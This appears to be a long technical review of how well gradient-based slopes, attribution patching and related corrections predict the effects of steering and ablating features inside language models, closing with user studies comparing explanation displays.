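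A study that settled the matter more generally would do this for many current models and report error rates for each step size. It would correct contribution scores for the side of the baseline the feature is on, and leave out output changes too small to matter. It would also include a response curve with only a few points among the methods compared, and give every method the same number of model runs.

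A low error rate would justify using scores to screen many features, but it wouldn't guarantee the answer for one loan applicant. To get that guarantee, the bank needs to either run the model again at the proposed income or have a reliable limit on the model's curvature between the applicant's actual and proposed incomes.

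## How far the slope predicts interventions on a language model's features

A slope is less useful the more a model's response curves over the range of changes people make. Researchers often edit a language model's internal features to control the model or find out how it works. They can check the slope by comparing the change it predicts with the change the edit produces.

### Changing a feature

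A sparse autoencoder's weighted sum approximates the activation H:

H ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_m d_m

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each coefficient c is that feature's strength in this activation. Most coefficients are zero. The sum only approximates H, and the difference is the reconstruction error.

Ablation subtracts a feature's term c·d, so the feature's own strength determines the size of the step. In steering, the researcher chooses the size and can push a feature far beyond any strength it reaches in ordinary text.

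### Steering with small and large steps

Guo and colleagues compared slopes with the effects of interventions in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. Their prompts came from eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital and subtracting two-digit numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

For each combination of feature and task, they averaged the slope along the feature's direction over the prompts. They then steered in both directions at the last position of each prompt and calculated a central difference, also averaged over prompts:

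T = [F(H + εd) − F(H − εd)] / 2ε

If the response is a straight line, T equals the slope for every step size ε.

The smallest step was a quarter of the standard deviation of activations for similar prompts along the feature's direction. At this step size, the slope had the right sign in all 380 combinations and was almost exactly the same size as T, with a median ratio between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. But these steps changed the answer's probability by a median of only 0.02% to 0.09%. Any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough step, so this result is mainly a check that the slopes were calculated correctly.

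Researchers often look for important features by regressing the output on a feature's strength across many prompts. This predicts the effect of steering much less accurately than the slope does. For the same 380 combinations, the regression coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and it had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the model.

For larger steps, which are a harder test of the slope, Guo and colleagues added 756 combinations selected with an importance test on observed activations. At steps of ten standard deviations, the slope still had the right sign for 712 of these 756 combinations and for 379 of the original 380.

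They then took the highest strength each feature reached on the test prompts and added it to the feature's existing strength, so a feature that was already active ended up above that maximum. The slope had the right sign for 93% to 98% of combinations, depending on the model and how the features had been selected. It differed from T by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of them. The steps were large enough to change the model's top choice for the start of the answer in 2% to 22% of cases.

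At five times the maximum, the slope was off by more than half its size for 65% to 74% of the combinations from the importance test and 39% to 60% of the others.

Well before this point, the slope became less useful for choosing a feature. Guo and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and task. The feature with the largest slope also had the largest T in all 28 for a step of one standard deviation, in 16 at the maximum strength, and in 5 at five times the maximum. Choosing at random would pick the feature with the largest T in about 3.

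### Curvature that a central difference misses

Agreement between the slope and T doesn't prove that the response is straight. By Taylor's theorem, for a smooth response,

T = F′ + ε²F‴/6 + …

The second-derivative term changes the output by the same amount in both directions, so it cancels in the subtraction, as does every other even-order term.

For example, the response t + t² has a slope of 1 at t = 0, and the central difference T is also 1 for every step size. For a step of 2, the slope predicts a change of 2 in the positive direction and −2 in the negative direction. The actual changes are 6 and 2, so steering either way raises the output even though T equals the slope.

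Guo and colleagues acknowledge that T doesn't test the effect in each direction separately. This is a serious limitation, because someone who steers a model moves the feature in only one direction. Averaging over prompts can also hide errors with opposite signs.

The disagreement at five times the maximum is stronger evidence about the shape of the responses. Even-order curvature can't explain it, but a response that levels off in both directions could. If a response has a slope of 1 but stays between −1 and 1, T is only 0.2 for a step of 5.

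### Removing one feature

Ablation is a better test because it moves the feature in one direction, and Guo and colleagues compared the prediction with the result separately for each prompt. They set one feature to zero at every position except the first and predicted the effect from the slopes on that prompt. This prediction method is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value.

| Model | Ablations | Correct sign | Correlation with the actual effect |
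|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 0.97 |

The percentages leave out ablations that had no effect. In all four models, the slope predicts well whether removing a feature will raise or lower the output. In the two Gemma models, it predicts the size of the change much less well, since a correlation of 0.6 means the predictions account for only about a third of the variation. A few large effects can lower the correlation a lot, and the slope is most likely to fail when effects are large.

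Errors also grow when several features change together. In the example where Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence with "Turkish", the slope predicted that removing one feature would raise the log-probability by 0.224 standard deviations, and it rose by 0.201. For a set of ten features chosen by their slopes, the predicted rise was 0.479 and the actual rise was 0.381, so the overestimate grew from 11% to 26%.

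When Guo and colleagues scaled such edits down, the error shrank roughly in proportion to the square of the edit's size in all four models, as the Taylor bound implies. For the full edits, interactions between the features accounted for more than half of the error only in Gemma-2-9B.

### Attribution graphs and jumps

Researchers also use slopes to predict how features affect one another. An attribution graph connects features at one layer to features at a later layer, and each connection's weight is a slope. Researchers can use these weights to estimate how removing any feature would change the features at later layers.

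*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested these estimates between neighbouring layers of small language models. Most of the autoencoders used a rule called TopK. The autoencoder gives every feature a score, then keeps the k largest positive scores as coefficients and sets all others to zero. In the main example, from Pythia-70M, it keeps 16 of 32,768 features.

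This rule makes the coefficients jump. Suppose the lowest selected score is 1 and another feature scores 0.95. The second feature's coefficient is 0 and stays at 0 under very small changes, so its slope is exactly 0. If an intervention raises its score by 0.1, it joins the selection and its coefficient jumps to 1.05. The coefficient of the feature it displaces drops from 1 to 0.

The derivatives at the starting point contain no information about this jump. The Taylor bound doesn't help either, because it requires the curvature to be bounded along the step, and at a jump it isn't. A kink is less harmful because the error it adds to the slope's prediction starts at zero and grows gradually as the step continues, whereas a jump adds its whole error as soon as the step crosses it.

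Li found that such jumps are common. In five pairs of public TopK autoencoders, removing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in the coefficients.

Attribution graphs normally keep the original selection, so they miss these features. Li proposes using the slopes to predict how the score of every feature changes, selected or not, and then applying the TopK rule again. The table gives the median error of both methods relative to the actual change in the coefficients, so predicting no change would give an error of 1. It also includes a pair of autoencoders that keep every positive score, which produces kinks but no jumps.

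| Autoencoders | Method | Feature removed | Feature halved | Feature reduced by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Original selection | 0.739 | 0.702 | 0.017 |
| TopK | New selection | 0.121 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| Every positive score | Original selection | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Every positive score | New selection | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

The slopes predicted the scores well, and most of the original error came from assuming that the selection wouldn't change. Li proves that selecting again gives the exact coefficients if the model's computation between the two layers is linear along the step. The remaining error of 0.121 therefore comes from curvature in the model itself. This error falls roughly in proportion to the step size, as expected from the Taylor bound for a relative error.

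Selecting again stops helping when the edit is large enough. When Li removed all 16 selected features together, the error was 0.670 with a new selection and 0.631 with the original one. Li also found that rerunning the next layer, which gives the exact answer, was faster than the new method for the number of interventions per position that a researcher would normally need.

### Smooth outputs behind jumping coefficients

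Better predictions of the coefficients didn't lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement, where the model should prefer the verb form that matches the subject. For each removed feature, Li inserted the predicted coefficients into the next layer and measured the change in the model's preference. The more accurate coefficients, which came from a new selection, gave an average error of 0.285. This was worse than the error of 0.146 with the original selection and 0.237 from predicting no change.

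The reconstruction error explains this result. When one feature replaces another in the selection, the autoencoder's weighted sum jumps but the model's activation changes smoothly, so the reconstruction error must jump the other way. Li found that the entering and leaving features represented a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the activation's actual change. The test inserted the new coefficients but kept the old reconstruction error, so nothing cancelled the excess.

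This is one task in a very small model, but the explanation doesn't depend on the task. The jumps occur in the autoencoder's description of the activation, while the model's own response can remain smooth. This also explains why Guo and colleagues got good predictions for the Gemma models, whose autoencoders have thresholds too. They edit the activation directly, and the model then continues without recalculating any coefficients.

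### The shape of a full steering curve

Steering at high strengths produces curves that a single slope cannot describe. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed these curves in a simplified model and measured them in eleven language models. They computed each steering vector v as the average activation for texts that express a concept, such as joy or evil, minus the average for ordinary or opposite texts. They then added αv to the activation, where α is the steering strength.

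The probability of most individual words rises with α, reaches a peak and falls. In the simplified model, a word's score before conversion to a probability changes at a constant rate m as α increases. Its probability p then changes at the rate

dp/dα = p · (m − m̄)

Here m̄ is the average rate over all words, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering moves probability towards words with high rates, so m̄ keeps rising. The words with the highest rate keep gaining probability, while any other word gains only until m̄ passes its own rate m and then declines.

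Suppose three words have starting probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rates of 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the probability of the second word.

| Steering strength α | Actual probability | Predicted from the slope at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 2.25 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.49 |

At a strength of 5, the slope predicts a large increase in the word's probability, but the word is less likely than it was without steering. The difference between any two words' scores still changes linearly with α, so a researcher who measures that difference would see no curvature in this example.

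Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the probability that the output expresses the concept, by contrast, mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. They sampled texts at each strength and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. There were some exceptions where the model began to produce punctuation or other degenerate text. On an S-shaped curve, the slope at zero strength can be small even if a moderate strength would have a large effect.

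A third kind of curve describes how much steering harms the model's general ability to predict text. For a perfectly trained model, the slope of this curve at α = 0 is zero, because otherwise a small push in one direction would improve the model. At first, the harm grows with the square of α, so it comes entirely from curvature. In the eleven models, the measured loss was U-shaped around zero. The slope would therefore not help decide how much steering a model can tolerate.

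At very large strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt. Language models repeatedly normalize their activations, which keeps their direction but removes most of the information about their length. Once αv is much larger than the original activation, the normalized result is nearly the same as for v alone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that each word's score approaches a fixed value determined by v. Every curve therefore levels off, while the change predicted by a non-zero slope keeps growing with α.

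Features from sparse autoencoders can also have effect curves that reverse. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct that is most active when the model gives disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity included such disclaimers. Strengthening the feature by 1,000 units reduced this to 0%. That is a large step compared with the average activation length of about 1,577. At 500 units, the model often adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although most of these answers were not fully coherent.

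Curves with similar shapes can bend for different reasons. A second feature's response had a similar rise and fall, but in that case the model had stopped producing coherent text. A third feature's response changed steadily in one direction.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that the model replaced ingredients and other content in its recipes with placeholder text only when they suppressed three features together. Suppressing any one of them at the same setting left the recipes intact. Because the combined edit was larger, they compared it with random edits that distorted the activation equally. By a strict test, placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 texts after the combined edit and 6 of 2,400 after the random ones, so the size of the edit can't fully explain the damage.

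### One slope for many prompts

Researchers sometimes summarize a steering vector by fitting a line to its average curve. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) introduced one such score, steerability, for questions with two possible answers, one of which matches the behaviour the researcher wants. The output is the model's score for the matching answer minus its score for the other. According to the paper, this difference should respond more linearly than a probability. Steerability is the slope of a line fitted to the average output at several steering strengths.

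Averaging the curve can cancel out opposite responses, so the effect may go in the wrong direction on many prompts even when the score is positive.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about behaviours such as preferring small immediate rewards to larger delayed ones. The average effect was positive, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the prompts. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets. Even in the six sets with the highest steerability scores, it was between 9.5% and 22.5%.

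Changing the prompts used to build the steering vectors didn't solve the problem. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that, with every type of training prompt tested, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on between 29% and 43% of prompts.

An interaction between the steering direction and the rest of the activation can cause these failures even without curvature. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples used to build the vector differed in similar directions. For the least steerable behaviours, the difference vectors were typically more than four times as long as their mean, so most of their content cancelled out in the averaging.

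At moderate steering strengths, a separate slope for each prompt could show on which prompts steering is likely to have an effect in the wrong direction, which a line fitted to the average curve can't show at any strength.

### Where a slope is good enough

The evidence for the slope is strongest for edits to one feature within its natural range of strengths, with a log-probability as the output. Within this range, the slope usually predicts the direction of an effect correctly. Its estimate of the effect's size is good enough for a first ranking in some models but not in others. The results for the Gemma models are a reason to check the top candidates by making the edits.

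The evidence that the slope predicts ablation is stronger than the evidence that it predicts steering at a feature's maximum strength, because the central difference can't detect even-order curvature. Running the model with the feature moved only in the intended direction would remove that doubt about steering. For steering at several times the natural maximum, the slope is a poor basis for choosing either a feature or a strength.

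This range suits searching for features much better than steering. A researcher searching through thousands of features for the few that affect an answer usually considers removing them, which is a fairly small edit, and has too many to test individually. Someone steering a model has normally already chosen a direction and wants to push it hard. It is then practical to test a handful of strengths on a sample of prompts, which can reveal where the effect peaks, where quality drops and which prompts produce the opposite effect.

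## Whether errors in slope estimates can be detected and corrected cheaply

Both Guo et al. and Li found bad slope estimates by making the edits and measuring the results. This is practical for a sample of features but not for every component of a large model. If an analyst could identify the bad estimates without patching, only those components would need an exact measurement or a response curve.

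### Repairs to the backward pass

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues fixed two known faults of attribution patching and called the result AtP\*. One fault is that saturated attention weights hide the effects of queries and keys. AtP\* recomputes these weights exactly with the patched query or key and uses slopes only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

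The second fault is cancellation. Suppose patching a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, a net change of 1. If the slope overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocks the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In Pythia-12B, this identified a few neurons with large effects that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. It helps less when the analyst averages effects over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to happen only on particular prompts.

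Important components may still rank too low after both repairs. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the low-ranked components. If groups with a given component have about the same average effect as groups without it, a statistical test puts an upper limit on that component's effect. The test works best when effects roughly add up, so strong interactions can make it less reliable.

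*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass more thoroughly. It treats attention weights and normalization factors as constants and replaces the slope of each activation function with the function's output divided by its input. That ratio is the function's average slope between zero and the current value. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the ratio is 0.5, although the slope is 0.

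RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both on 100 pairs of prompts like Nanda's example with John and Mary. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of exact patches, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The researchers chose this case to highlight the improvement, which was smaller for attention layers.

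*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) examines components that can replace each other. If a head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information, suppressing one shifts the attention to the other and leaves the output the same, while suppressing both changes the output. The slope for each position is close to zero, which is correct for a single patch but misleading for the pair. The paper's method, GIM, flattens the attention weights during the backward pass so that these slopes don't vanish.

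GIM also halves the slopes of products, because gradient times input counts a product twice, as it did with xz. In one of the paper's examples, a query and a key both depend on the same input. Setting that input to zero lowers their product by 180, but the slope predicts a fall of 360.

Zhang and Wang later found that GIM estimated the effects of single patches less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. GIM therefore can't be used as a general correction for single-component estimates, though this isn't a fair test of the method, which is designed to estimate joint effects.

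### A score for unreliable estimates

None of these repairs tells the analyst which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang derive a warning from the second-order Taylor expansion, which splits the effect of a patch into g·δ, ½δᵀHδ and a remainder. Attribution patching reports g·δ and leaves out the rest. Their reliability score is the size of the quadratic term relative to the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|)

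If the remainder is small, R is approximately the relative error, so a higher score means a less accurate estimate, despite the name. With a score of 0.1, the estimate is probably off by about 10%. With a score of 1, the missing term may double the estimate or cancel it.

The matrix H has a million entries for an activation of 1,000 numbers, but a computer can find the Hessian-vector product Hδ without calculating H itself. This takes two backward passes. The first gives the slopes g. The computer then takes the dot product of g and δ, which is a single number, and the second pass differentiates that number.

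Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. They counted an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%, and flagged every component with a score above 0.3. The flags caught 89% of the bad estimates (the recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (the precision). They flagged 40% of all components, so the figures work out as follows for every 1,000:

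| | Error above 50% | Smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 144 | 256 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 582 |

An unflagged estimate has about a 3% chance of being badly wrong, compared with 16% before screening. The many false alarms waste compute but do no other harm.

The score works better for components that matter more. Zhang and Wang divided components into four groups by the size of the patch, and again by the size of the true effect. In every group except the lowest, a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one more than 97% of the time.

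A low reliability score still doesn't guarantee an accurate slope estimate, because the score measures curvature only at the start of the patch. At an input of 0, the logistic function has a slope of 0.25 and a curvature of 0, so the score is 0. For a patch that raises the input from 0 to 10, the slope estimate is a rise of 2.5 in the probability, but the actual rise is about 0.5. The function min(x, 1) + xz has the same problem at x = 2.

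The remainder bound, L‖δ‖³/6, covers such cases in principle, but the analyst has to know L, the limit on how fast the curvature changes. Zhang and Wang estimated L from three points along each patch, which can miss the fastest change. The resulting bound held for 82% of estimates in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. For sparse autoencoders, Li uses a second-order bound to mark the features whose selection can't be determined from the slope. The range of undecided scores widens with the square of the edit's size.

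### Adding the missing curvature

The obvious correction is to add the quadratic term to the estimate:

g·δ + ½δᵀHδ

The reliability score already contains δᵀHδ, so an analyst who has calculated the score can make this correction without extra computation. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged heads in GPT-2 captured 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute, but the 28% seems to exclude the compute used to score every head. Flagging can still save compute if the next step is more computationally intensive, such as calculating a curve.

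The correction can overshoot when the patch is large. Suppose a patch moves the input of a logistic function from −3 to 7, so the probability rises from 0.05 to nearly 1.

| Method | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Slope at the start | 0.45 |
| One-step correction | 2.50 |
| Five-step correction | 0.97 |
| Actual change | 0.95 |

The curve bends upwards at −3 but starts bending downwards at 0. The one-step correction applies the curvature at −3 to the whole patch. The five-step correction divides the patch into five equal parts and recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each. Using K steps reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

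Zhang and Wang tested these corrections for attention heads on 14 combinations of model and task. In the names task, the model has to identify who received something, as in Nanda's example. In the years task, it completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. In the factual task, it supplies facts such as where a landmark is. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column is for the average of ten slopes along the patch, which is Integrated Gradients for a single head. Dashes mark results they don't report.

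| Model and task | Slope | One step | Five steps | Ten slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

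One step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations but raised it from 22% to 47% for Pythia-410M on the names task. Zhang and Wang attribute this increase to patches too large for a single Taylor expansion. Five steps reduced the error to 18%.

On the factual tasks, even the five-step correction left most of the error, and curvature probably isn't the reason. The average slope along a patch converges to the exact effect as the number of points grows, so ten slopes should come close for a smooth network. But in Pythia-410M they left an error of 63.9%, almost the same as the five-step correction. On the names task in that model, 35 slopes gave an error of 18.5%, slightly worse than ten. Since the two methods agree with each other but not with the reference, they have probably converged to a different quantity, perhaps because the set-up differs in some detail between the estimates and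 the patches. The table is therefore good evidence that the corrections work where the error nearly vanishes, but it doesn't reliably show how much error curvature causes elsewhere.

Patching a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names changes the output by 0.765, the seventh-largest effect among 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so an analyst who kept the top 20 heads would have dropped it. Its reliability score was 1.32. The one-step correction raised the head to 12th, high enough to keep, but the corrected estimate of 0.404 was still only about half the true effect.

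### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from the rest of the network, not the patched component. For neurons, they compared the curvature of the activation function with the curvature of the model's final output. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting estimates with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%.

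This is a good reason not to use that curvature as a detector, but it doesn't show that the activation function contributes little. If z is the neuron's input, φ the activation function and M the model's output as a function of a = φ(z), then by the chain rule

d²M/dz² = M′(a)·φ″(z) + M″(a)·φ′(z)²

The activation function's curvature, φ″(z), affects the output only in proportion to M′(a), the slope of the output with respect to the neuron's activation. The local correction that Zhang and Wang describe, ½φ″(z)δ², leaves out M′(a). A neuron with a highly curved activation function but no influence on the output would therefore get a large correction, so the poor results aren't surprising.

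Measurements suggest that the activation function strongly affects the error of attribution patching. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for neurons patched before the activation function and 4% for neurons patched after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35% and 6%.

Patching before or after the activation function has the same true effect, provided the replacement values correspond. Sloped-based estimates are more accurate when the patch comes after the function, because they avoid one non-linearity, and this requires no extra computation. Kramár and colleagues patched neurons after the activation function for this reason. The same correction isn't available for attention heads, because their outputs enter the residual stream linearly and all of the error arises later.

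### Learning the error from a few patches

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026), Zhang and Wang, now with Minxing Zheng, replace second derivatives with exact patches. An exact patch gives a component's true effect and so shows the error in its estimate. If other components have similar errors, the same patch can help correct those too. They call the method Guided-AP and use it in two ways.

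On a single prompt, it starts from slope estimates for every neuron in a layer and has a budget of 256 exact patches:

1. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and pick 64 neurons spread evenly across the groups.
2. Patch these 64 neurons and find the median error of their estimates.
3. Use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.
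4. Add the median error to the estimates of all neurons not yet patched.

The comparison method used the same running time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates, without shifting the others. In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's error was 17% lower than this method's on the names task, 26% lower on the factual task and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. Each task had 100 prompts, and Guided-AP had the lower error on at least 96 of them. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, its error was 11% to 24% lower.

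The shift helps because errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign. In about half of the Gemma cases, at least three quarters of a layer's errors had the same sign. The 64 neurons also have to be representative. When the researchers calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks.

These percentages are reductions in an error that was already small. Summed over all neurons in a layer, plain attribution patching was off by 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect, and Guided-AP reduced this to between 0.7% and 1.2%. Part of the measured gain may reflect rounding, since a more precise calculation of the reference effects gave reductions of 10% to 23%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Adding the same amount to every unpatched estimate doesn't change their order, so the shift is more useful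 for estimating the size of effects than for ranking them.

Guided-AP can also correct estimates of a component's average effect over many prompts. The researchers made 1,600 exact patches of attention heads, spread over 50 prompts, and calculated the average error for each patched head. They then added that error to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts, without patching anything on those prompts. On the factual task, this lowered the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although they had patched fewer than a fifth of the heads. Using the 1,600 measured effects directly as averages gave 6 to 15 times as much error as correcting the estimates did.

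On the names task, the same procedure raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they patched heads on prompts where the estimated effect was large, and errors there may differ from those on other prompts. On subject–verb agreement, they could not establish an improvement in either model. An analyst would therefore need to run some exact patches on new prompts to check whether the correction helps on a given task.

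### What corrections and measurements cost

An exact patch of one component takes one forward pass, so correcting the slope estimate for a single component is worthwhile only if the correction takes less compute than that. Integrated Gradients along the patch always takes more, because each point on the path needs a forward and a backward pass. Its average converges to the same value that the exact patch gives.

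Zhang and Wang estimate that averaging ten slopes for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would take about 25 days per task on one GPU. They say their own method, which takes 2.4 to 28.7 hours, is the only second-order correction practical at this scale. But averaging ten slopes per head requires 10,240 forward and backward passes for each prompt, while patching every head takes 1,024 forward passes, and Zhang and Wang had to do that patching anyway to get the true effects for their comparison.

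A Hessian-vector product for one component also takes more computation than a patch. In theory, it takes about as much as four evaluations of the function, according to a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts. In practice, the product took two to three times as long as a gradient in the software library JAX, and four to five times as long in PyTorch for two of the three networks tested. The gap was larger in the Guided-AP experiments, where one product took as long as about 15 exact patches in Qwen3-8B. The patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time, so better software might narrow the gap.

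The Guided-AP experiments also compared whole methods on Gemma-2-9B, whose layers have 14,336 neurons each. The table gives each method's error as a share of the total effect and its running time per layer and prompt.

| Method | Names: error | Names: seconds | Factual: error | Factual: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes only | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
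| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 | 1.76% | 169 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0% | 125 | 0% | 53 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 and left nearly all of the original error, because it didn't change the other neurons' estimates. Even the one-step correction was slower and less accurate than patching the neurons with the largest estimates.

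Correcting slopes with Hessian-vector products would take much less compute if one product could serve all components, as one backward pass does for slopes. Zhang and Wang describe such a version, but it changes what the correction measures. Take the product xz at x = 2 and z = 1. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 2, which the slope predicts exactly. A single Hessian-vector product for removing both features would change this prediction to a fall of 1, because it includes half of the interaction between x and z. In the Guided-AP experiments on Qwen3-8B, a head's interactions with all other heads together were typically 77 times as large as its own curvature, so a shared product would mostly contain interactions.

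Correcting slope estimates takes less compute than measuring effects directly when one correction improves the estimates for many components. AtP\*'s attention fix, GIM and RelP change the backward pass, and each covers the whole model in a few passes. Guided-AP's shift uses 64 patches to improve thousands of estimates. On the names task in Gemma-2-9B, patching the largest estimates took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP to get the error below 1%. On subject–verb agreement, patching the largest estimates reached the same target with only 32 patches, so Guided-AP was slower. Its correction of average effects saves more compute than it uses only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts, on the tasks where it helps.

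Each new point on a response curve takes as much compute as a patch. At the speeds measured on Gemma-2-9B, ten-point curves for every neuron in one layer would take 9 to 21 minutes per prompt, which is too slow for searching the whole model. Curves are practical for a shortlist of neurons. In the time that the one-step correction took for 256 neurons, an analyst could have measured 8 to 20 points on each neuron's curve.

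### Changes between the endpoints

Every method in this comparison is meant to estimate a finite difference, which doesn't show whether the output rises and falls between the two endpoints. For min(x, 1) + xz at z = −0.5, the slope at x = 0 predicts that raising x to 2 will raise the output by 1. An exact patch exposes the error by giving the true difference, 0, but it doesn't show the peak at x = 1. Neither does any correction that aims to match the patch's result.

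Detecting the rise takes at least one measurement partway, as does the non-linearity measure. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a check of this kind on a model that answers questions about images. The experiment moved the model's internal activations in small steps from their values for a corrupted image to their values for the clean one. If the model couldn't handle the intermediate activations, its accuracy should have dipped or stalled along the way. The results suggest that this didn't happen, at least for the one model and type of corruption tested.

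Multi-step methods already collect some of this information. On the path from x = 0 to x = 2, a five-step correction would calculate slopes of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 before adding up the steps. Printing those slopes would reveal the reversal without further computation. The reversal would matter to someone who plans to steer the feature to an intermediate strength, but not to someone who only wants to know the effect of a full replacement.

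## Whether people predict a model better from curves than from scores

A response curve contains more information than a score, but the extra information only helps people who can use it. Researchers test whether people can use an explanation by showing it to them and asking them to predict the model's outputs. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and predict the new output after a stated change to the input.

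A simple counterfactual test could use the four response curves that have the same contribution score. It would ask people what happens to the model's output if x goes from 2 to 2.5. Someone with the curve could read off the answer, but someone who knows only the score would have to guess.

People can succeed at forward simulation without understanding much about the model. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a classifier's labels from five features. Everyone who saw signed attribution scores added up the bars for each label and picked the larger total. SHAP scores add up to the output gap, so this works even for someone with no idea how the model responds to its features. In a stricter test, where the scores were hidden before the prediction, the students tried to remember which feature values had gone with which scores, as if piecing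 together a rough curve from memory.

### Six displays of the same loan decisions

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared curves and scores in a study of 438 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each person saw one type of display for seven loan scenarios. They answered questions about whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards yes or no. The study measured comprehension as the number of correct answers and trust as the total of several ratings.

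| Display | Comprehension | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| LIME bars | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot (bars laid end to end) | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot (one bar with opposing sections) | 38.7 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (a coloured table of contributions) | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| Response curves | 23.9 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 53.9 |

People scored poorly with the curves, but most of the questions were about contributions. With LIME, 27.8 of the 41.2 points came from identifying which features pushed the decision in each direction. LIME and SHAP show this directly by colour, while a curve shows it only if the reader knows the baseline.

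The study also used SHAP's ranking of the features for every display, but its tutorial taught people who saw curves to judge importance by how much the output varied. The two measures can differ, because a curve that rises and then returns to its baseline varies a lot but gives a contribution of zero.

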